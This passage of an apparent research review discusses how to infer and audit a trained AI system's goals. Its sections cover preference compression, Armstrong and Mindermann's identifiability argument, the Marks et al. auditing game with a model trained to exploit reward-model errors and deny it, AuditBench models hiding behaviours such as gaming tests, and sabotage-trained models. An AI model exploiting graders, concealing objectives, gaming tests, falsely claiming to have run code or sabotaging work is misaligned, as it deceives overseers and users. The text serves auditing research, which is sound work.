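| 33,000 | 33,000 bits | about 30,160 bits |

For the 65 choices in the experiment, the constitution is more than eight times as long as the record of the choices themselves, although the paper's subtitle refers to compressing preferences. The principles save more length than they add only after about 4,900 choices. They do give a person less to read, because each choice comes with two whole answers.

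Even with 33,000 choices, the saving is under 9 per cent, and nearly all the remaining bits encode errors. This doesn't mean that people's preferences can't be put into words. Four people had judged each AlpacaEval pair, and a coin toss settled the ties, so no rule could predict every label. A small reward model that Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned on the same choices was hardly more accurate, at 69 per cent.

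Without the principles, GPT-4o as judge reproduced 73 per cent of the original choices, so describing 10,000 of them would take about 8,480 bits and no constitution. Adding the principles made the description longer and the predictions worse. One likely reason is that the prompt required the judge to choose at random whenever the principles didn't apply, which kept it from using anything else it had learned about good answers. For a judge that has already learned what people like, a constitution is useful mainly where the choices differ from common preferences.

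The same calculation can rank single principles. Findeis and colleagues tested some suspicious ones on 7,490 PRISM choices. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97 per cent of the choices and was right on 57.7 per cent of those, which saves about 125 bits. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 18 per cent but was right on 71.6 per cent of those, which saves about 184 bits. Each principle takes roughly 100 bits to state. Ranking the two only by how often they applied would put them in the wrong order.

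### The reader supplies part of the rule

The description length so far leaves out the model that interprets the principles, but how well a constitution works depends on that model. Findeis and colleagues gave one constitution for the reversed choices to three models. GPT-4o reproduced 70 per cent of the choices with it, and two Claude 3 models reproduced 59 and 60 per cent. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced only 39 per cent with constitutions that GPT-4o had written, which is worse than guessing, apparently because it kept following its own preferences.

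In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of principles isn't yet a rule for making decisions, because it doesn't settle what to do when "be brief" and "be thorough" favour different answers. They selected up to 30 principles for each of 18 combinations of dataset and model, and applied them in two ways. A language model that read the whole list reproduced 64.5 per cent of new choices, and a simple majority vote among the principles reproduced 60.7 per cent. The two methods agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

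Rewriting vague principles using examples where they had failed brought the two methods closer, to 65.5 and 64.6 per cent, with 78 per cent agreement. This suggests that the language model had been filling gaps in the original list with its own preferences. The rewriting did little for a related problem. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73 per cent of the time, while a single model, run twice, chose the same answer about 80 per cent of the time. So part of the rule depends on the model that interprets the principles, and the length of the English text doesn't measure that part.

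Clifford and colleagues also prove that a decision tree that exactly follows the majority of 29 principles needs at least 2^14 = 16,384 endpoints, even though "go with the majority" is a short instruction. A tree that tries the principles in a fixed order and obeys the first one that applies needs only 59 endpoints. An auditor who measured complexity by tree size would therefore judge the majority rule to be far more complex than the fixed-order rule.

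### Preferences that nobody had listed

Inverse Constitutional AI depends on a language model to propose the right explanations. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for differences between the answers first and name them afterwards. They represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the difference from 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model then describes each feature, and a second one checks the description on new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

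In data from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Inverse Constitutional AI had missed this preference. Movva and colleagues used this short description to locate the source of a fault in the learned objective. They reversed the 1,000 choices where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9 to 46 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its other scores hardly changed.

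How much the 32 features explain depends on the dataset. Movva and colleagues found that, on average, the features achieved 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93 per cent for Chatbot Arena but only 30 per cent for HH-RLHF, a collection of choices about helpful and harmless answers. Part of that gap comes from the features' narrow vocabulary, which describes the answers but not the request. Predictions for HH-RLHF improved when the researchers used a richer set of numbers that took the request into account.

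A correct description of the choices can still suggest the wrong goal. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points, even though three quarters of the people choosing placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the request. People probably rejected these answers for being off topic, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability itself.

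Preference data alone doesn't determine which values a reward model learns. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different language models acquire different values even when the source and quantity of the preference data are the same. An auditor therefore has to describe the reward model as well as the data.

He and colleagues do this with a test that would be hard to run on people. Their program proposes an explanation for why one answer scored higher, such as a particular way of opening. Another model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. For three reward models, explanations from GPT-4o passed 35 to 38 per cent of the time. Explanations from the best explainers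 trained on the outcomes of such tests passed 41 to 48 per cent. An explanation can fail because it is wrong or because the rewriting changed something else that mattered.

### The same behaviour, several goals

People tend to choose longer answers. They might want length itself, or they might want thoroughness and mistake length for it. A two-part code uses the same number of bits in either case, because it only describes what people chose.

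Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is quite general. They separate an agent into a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. In symbols,

planner(reward) = behaviour

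Even if we know exactly what the agent would do in every situation, every reward function fits, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed behaviour. An assistant that tried to help the agent on this evidence could do very badly, because whatever it did, some reward function would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest account, the planner and reward function with the smallest combined Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. Take any pair that fits, including the true one. A short extra program can run the planner on the reward function to get the behaviour, and then repackage that behaviour in one of three ways:

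- a planner that always behaves like this, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does anyway
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty of 1 for whatever the agent does anyway

Each of these is at most slightly more complex than the pair we started from, so all three are always close to the simplest. A fourth construction reverses the sign of every reward and adds a planner that reverses it back, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. Describing an agent as wanting something and pursuing it sensibly is therefore about as simple as describing it as wanting the opposite and always acting against that goal.

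The painting robot shows how this affects a goal's description length. Suppose it takes 60 bits to specify what the robot paints, 50 bits to specify white things, and 10 bits to specify how the robot's choices relate to its goal. As before, "not" adds no bits.

| How the robot chooses | Its goal | Bits for the planner | Bits for the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does what serves its goal best | To cover whatever is bright in ultraviolet | 10 | 60 | 70 |
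| It does what serves its goal worst | Not to cover whatever is bright in ultraviolet | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| It covers whatever is bright in ultraviolet, regardless of any goal | None | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| It does its best, but its camera mistakes ultraviolet brightness for whiteness | To cover white things | 70 | 50 | 120 |

All four accounts predict the same brushstrokes, but the goal takes 60 bits, 0 bits or 50 bits depending on which account we accept. The robot's goal therefore has no definite length until we decide what counts as the goal and what counts as a mistake. Choosing the simplest account doesn't settle this, because three accounts tie for simplest, and if the robot really does want white things, the true account is the longest of the four.

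Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the true account of a human being is also more complex than these rivals. People have many specific biases, and judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time. An account of which choices are mistakes has to include all of that. The argument also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the repackaging adds little length. Someone could rig a language to make the true account shortest, but they would have to know the true account first.

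### Assumptions and inside evidence

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that we share assumptions about how people plan, which they call normative assumptions. We already make one when we say that a system's goal is what its choices lead towards. This rules out a robot that always defeats its own purposes, but we still can't tell whether the camera is at fault. If we also assume that the robot uses whatever information it has, we can test this by giving it a second camera that sees as people do. A robot that wanted white things covered should then paint the gloss door. Without the second assumption, its new behaviour would again fit any goal.

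*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) builds assumptions of this kind into a preference model. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we suspect that small classes mattered and that alphabetical order didn't. A standard preference model starts without such assumptions. The paper's method has a language model suggest reasons for many choices, condenses these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth, and restricts the preference model to those. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, this predicted new choices better than restricting the model to random dimensions. Letting people correct the reasons inferred for their choices could improve the predictions further.

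Better predictions show that the assumptions help when data are scarce, but they can't show that the assumptions identify the right goal, since rival accounts of the same behaviour predict equally well. The participants' corrections are more relevant to identifying the goal because they are evidence about reasons. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

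Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns an observer who knows only the behaviour, but we can also look inside an artificial system. With a reward model, half the problem is already solved, because the score is a separate number and developers know that training pushes a language model towards high scores. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a search inside one such model for the features that raise or lower the score, and a handwritten answer that exploits them. A language model trained on the scores has no output labelled "reward", so *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses probes to estimate, from such a model's activity, what feedback it has learned to predict, and compares the estimates with the real feedback.

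Evidence from inside the robot could show whether it represents whiteness at all, and so whether "it wants white things but sees them badly" is a serious possibility. We would still need assumptions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and found that they still favoured length, flattery and overconfidence. A simple change to the models' internal activity reduced some of these tendencies without making the scores worse overall, while others persisted. This helps show which tendencies can be separated from the rest of what the models reward. But the researchers had to decide that favouring flattery was a bias, and not part of the goal, before they could try to remove it.

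## A language model trained to please its graders, and what auditors could find

Auditors who name a trained system's goal usually can't check their answer, because nobody knows what the goal is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by training a known goal into a language model and asking four teams to find it. The goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would dislike the result. The same behaviour can also be described as a list of unrelated habits, so the experiment offers a way to distinguish a single concept from a list.

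### Fifty-two invented errors

Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in four steps:

1. They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate and mark down medical answers that suggest seeing a doctor.
2. They had another model write 522,670 documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these errors. They trained Haiku on the documents. On multiple-choice questions about the study, it then gave the correct answers an average probability of 90 per cent, compared with 42 per cent before.
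3. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by having it imitate example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each error it exploited. They removed any example answer to which one of the other five errors could have applied.
4. During the reinforcement learning, they also penalised any mention of errors in reward models, including in reply to questions designed to extract a confession.

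The model's five held-out habits were including a colour word in Spanish answers, complimenting the user in Chinese answers, following a poem with extra rhymes about the task, avoiding any mention of climate change when discussing the environment, and ending legal discussions by telling witnesses of crimes to call 911. According to Marks and colleagues, the only link between the 52 habits is what the model has learned about reward models.

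The table shows how often the model displayed a habit when it had the opportunity. The rates don't start at zero because, for instance, some of the untrained model's recipes already contained chocolate.

| Stage of training | 47 trained habits | 5 held-out habits |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
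| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The held-out habits became much more common, although no example answer was meant to show them. When the researchers left out the documents but kept the rest of the training, these habits rose only from 17 to 20 per cent, so most of the increase depended on what the model had read about reward models.

A few held-out habits had slipped through the filter into the example answers. To check whether this explained the result, Marks and colleagues trained another version without example answers, and the held-out habits still increased. The reinforcement learning could also have strengthened a held-out habit whenever it appeared in the same answer as a trained one. The researchers think that if the two kinds of habit tended to appear together, it was probably because the model already connected both with pleasing reward models.

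### Telling a concept from a list

Suppose that each habit takes 15 words to state, at 10 bits a word. A list of 47 habits then takes 7,050 bits, while the phrase "do whatever the graders rate highly" takes 60. But a reader couldn't predict chocolate in an omelette from the phrase alone. They would also need to know what the model has learned about graders. Stating all 52 errors takes 7,800 bits, so the phrase saves nothing for a reader who has to be told all of them.

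Like "whatever makes people laugh", the phrase is a pointer, but an auditor with access to this model could look up what it points to. When the researchers asked the model directly about the Oxford study, it could list all 52 errors.

We can also derive predictions from the phrase that we can't derive from the list. The other five should have stayed near 20 per cent if the model had learned only 47 separate habits, but risen, as they did, if it had learned to please graders. In general, we can tell one concept from a list by finding cases that the concept covers and the list omits, and checking whether the system treats them like the listed ones. The new cases should have as little as possible in common with the old ones apart from the concept. Chocolate in a recipe and a compliment in Chinese meet this condition well, but a second habit about desserts would not.

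A successful test doesn't show which concept the model has learned. The narrower phrase "Do whatever the Oxford study says graders like" also predicts the five held-out habits. Marks and colleagues in effect tested this by giving the model several news articles, one of which reported a new error in reward models, such as a preference for the word "riveting". They then asked the model about a different article and checked whether its answer showed the new habit. As a control, they attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. The final model adopted the habit more often when the article attributed it to reward models, whereas before the third step of training there was almost no difference. This favours the broader phrase. However, the difference also grew somewhat in a version of the model that was not trained on the documents, and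 the researchers don't know why.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents. They taught it to prefer answers that exploited many errors over answers that exploited few, and the held-out habits again increased. But announcing new errors in a prompt had only a small effect, and the margins of error for reward models and the controls largely overlapped. So the Llama model may have learned something narrower than the Haiku model did, perhaps closer to "do what the Oxford study describes".

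They also trained a version only to imitate the high-scoring answers. It showed the trained habits more often, but the held-out ones less often than it had just after reading the documents. By the test above, this version learned something more like a list. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest another possibility, that their filter missed some answers where a held-out habit could have appeared but didn't, so the model learned to leave it out. An auditor who saw only the trained habits would have trouble telling the two versions apart.

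### Four teams look for the goal

Marks and colleagues then gave the Haiku model to four teams who knew nothing about its goal. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The data included 4.5 million sequences of mostly ordinary text, of which one in 10,000 came from the invented documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only talk to the model. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting supposed errors in reward models and identify more than 90 per cent of the 52 errors.

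| Team | Access | Time to the key discovery | Evidence that led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | 1.5 hours, by one person | An internal feature that responded to the invented documents |
| 2 | The same | 11 hours (31 person-hours) | Odd habits, then a similar feature |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours (10 person-hours) | Hints from the model, then a search of the data |
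| 4 | Conversation only | Not found in over 14 hours (over 70 person-hours) | – |

A member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and inspected the features that became active. After almost 200 features, they found one that responded to text about errors in reward models. The researchers later put the same sentence into an ordinary search by meaning, which didn't use the model, and one of the invented documents came up in 20th place. This result casts doubt on the initial impression that the team member had read hidden knowledge from the model.

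The model's features can help where searching the training data fails. If an auditor searches the data with a recipe that oddly contains chocolate, the results are other recipes. But while the model writes such a recipe, its active features include one for errors in reward models.

Team 2 gave the model a prompt listing the odd habits the team had collected. The eighth most active feature was for errors in reward models. This is a promising way to look for what the items on a list have in common, because the team didn't have to guess the answer first.

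Team 3 wrote the start of the model's reply as a supposedly private note about what it should remember not to mention. They sampled hundreds of continuations and noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study. Searching the training data for those words would have led them to the documents, but they had found the documents slightly earlier by searching for a fictional name that kept appearing in them. Auditors would be unlikely to have a clue like that name in a real audit.

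Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but found at most seven of its habits, fewer than 15 per cent. They couldn't rule out that someone had trained each habit into the model separately. The training data would have helped, because it contained no demonstrations of some of the habits. An auditor can use generalisation as a test only if they know which cases the training covered.

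The four teams differed in size and experience, so we can't tell from their times which method is best. The first three teams' data also included documents that described the goal, an advantage real auditors may not have. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single AI agent solved the same game 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

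Marks and colleagues found that when the Haiku model continued a text about "the assistant" instead of speaking as the assistant, it revealed relevant information 11.4 per cent of the time. The same method almost never worked on the Llama model in the open replication after it was trained against confessions. But Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature in the Llama model that was active when it quoted a country's population, added a needless decimal place, recommended films or urged the user to vote, and also on the invented documents. That one feature responds to such different habits is further evidence of a shared concept. In the original Llama model, though, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor without the documents might not have known how to label it.

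### Short goals that auditors still missed

One model with one goal can't show how well auditing works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

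An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. When the agent could only talk to the model, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text.

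Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced accurate evidence but didn't help the agents, which often neglected them. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. One adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the adjusted model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

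Agents sometimes had the right evidence but failed to see what it meant. One model wrote programs that only returned the expected answers to a set of tests, and presented them as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder revealed active features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agents had summaries describing this pattern but mistook it for sycophancy.

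Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. All 14 behaviours can be described in a line or two, so a short description can be hard to find even when the language already has every word it needs. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. The length of a description is therefore a poor guide to how long an auditor will need to find it.

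These experiments can't show how often training produces goals with long descriptions, because researchers planted every goal. They began with an English description and trained the model to fit it, so if the training worked as intended, the goal was bound to have a short description in human words. Planting the goals may also have made them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an unplanned goal might have more diffuse origins.

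### Testing a goal that someone has guessed

If a goal can be described briefly in familiar concepts, an auditor can guess it and test the guess. Asking the model may not be enough, since a behaviour might appear only in circumstances the auditor hasn't thought of. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require knowing those circumstances. The test is to train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while adjusting only a small, randomly chosen share of its parameters, usually between 3 and 25 per cent. A model that already has the hidden behaviour learns to show it openly, while a similar model without it learns much less.

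In the first experiment, five models misbehaved, for example by ignoring flaws in the user's reasoning or leaving out risks, but only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Ten ways of prompting the models failed to distinguish them from well-behaved ones, but the limited training distinguished all five. This training also worked on seven AuditBench models when the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour, so an auditor's guess may not have to be exactly right.

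The test roughly measures description length, with the model itself as the vocabulary. If changing a few parameters is enough to produce a behaviour, that behaviour has a short description relative to the model.

Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code that it hasn't run. Training 5 per cent of the parameters in a small add-on to the model produced this behaviour 64 per cent as strongly as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in this model. But other researchers had already found and named the false claims about running code, so this result doesn't show that unplanned behaviours generally have short descriptions. Nobody has yet tested the method in a realistic audit.

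### Searching for the rest of a list

If a goal is a long disjunction, finding one item doesn't help an auditor find the next. Suppose a model has 52 unrelated habits and each probe, such as a conversation on a random subject, reveals one of them, with all 52 equally likely. Once the auditor has found k habits, the next probe reveals a new one with probability (52 − k)/52, so finding another takes 52/(52 − k) probes on average. Adding these averages gives the totals in the table.

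| Habits found | Average number of probes |
|---|---|
| 26 (half) | 36 |
| 47 (just over 90%) | 117 |
| 51 | 184 |
| 52 (all) | 236 |

The last five habits take about as many probes as the first 47. An auditor who stops after 36 probes has a report that is accurate but omits half the goal, and nothing in it shows what is missing. Once the three successful teams knew about the errors in reward models, they could read the documents or ask the model for the full list instead of discovering the habits one at a time.

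Real habits aren't equally likely to appear. Of the 52 in this experiment, 15 concern a particular programming language and 9 concern a human language other than English. Someone who spoke to the model only in English and never mentioned code could find at most 28 of them, however many probes they used.

An auditor can at least estimate how much is missing. A standard method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is to divide the number of habits seen exactly once by the number of probes. If 12 habits have turned up only once in 117 probes, the next probe has roughly a 10 per cent chance of revealing a new one. This works only for further probes of the same kind, so the English speaker couldn't use it to estimate the chance of finding the habits in Korean.

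### When the word is missing

Sometimes the list is long only because the auditor lacks a concept. The auditor would then do better to look for what the known items share than to run more probes. Team 2 did this when they gave the model its own habits and looked at which features became active. Luckily for them, the feature they found responded to plain English documents about reward models. For a concept without a name, the auditor would have a feature and a set of examples with no obvious theme. Tools that turn internal activity into text might help describe the concept, or people might learn it from examples, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's concepts.

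Before relying on a new concept, the auditor should check that the model uses it. Marks and colleagues strengthened and weakened individual features and measured the effect on words such as "chocolate" in a recipe. The features for errors in reward models had large effects, though strengthening one often made the habit less likely, for reasons the researchers don't yet understand. The auditor can then test the concept on new cases, as the held-out habits tested the phrase about graders. If it predicts them, it is useful even if its only name is a feature number.

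The hardest case is a goal like the one about the two fence posts, which depends on a distinction the auditor can't detect, even with instruments or access to the model's internal activity. The auditor can still test behaviour. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no serious harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. But a service that handles a million conversations a day could still have up to about 1,000 harmful ones a day. The estimate also assumes that the test conversations resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

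Another option is to limit the harm the system could do, whatever its goal is. A robot with ten litres of paint can't cover the whole farm, and the owner can be sure of that without knowing anything about its goal.

### The whole goal or only its dangerous consequences

The owner may mainly want to know whether the robot will ever paint the sheep. That question is short even if a full description of the goal would run to thousands of items. Knowing the goal might not answer the question, since an owner who had worked out the rule about ultraviolet would still have to find out how much ultraviolet wool reflects. Leaving the robot with a sheep under supervision would be a quicker way to find out.

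Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this narrower kind in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor reviewed the results. Within two hours, the auditor correctly sorted all five models into saboteurs and non-saboteurs. The auditor could do this without working out that only one of the saboteurs had learned a background story in which Claude turns against Anthropic because of the company's misconduct.

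The agent's report and average scores identified only one of the three. Its assessments of individual conversations were almost always correct, but it lost the clearest evidence when it summarised thousands of them, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The human auditor caught the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues caution that these models did not try to hide the sabotage, so the result is little evidence about models that do.

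If careful tests could rule out the consequences that matter, I would not require a complete description of a model's goal before deciding whether to release it. But the auditor has to think of those consequences first, and a phrase such as "does no harm" leaves out as much as the wish for one's mother to be far from a burning building.

Knowing the goal can help an auditor find dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Most of the Haiku model's habits are harmless, so an auditor with only a list of 40 of them might see little reason to worry. An auditor who knew that the model does what it has learned graders like would ask what else it might learn about them. If it encountered a claim that reward models give higher scores to programmers' reports that omit failed tests, it might well start omitting failed tests from its own reports.
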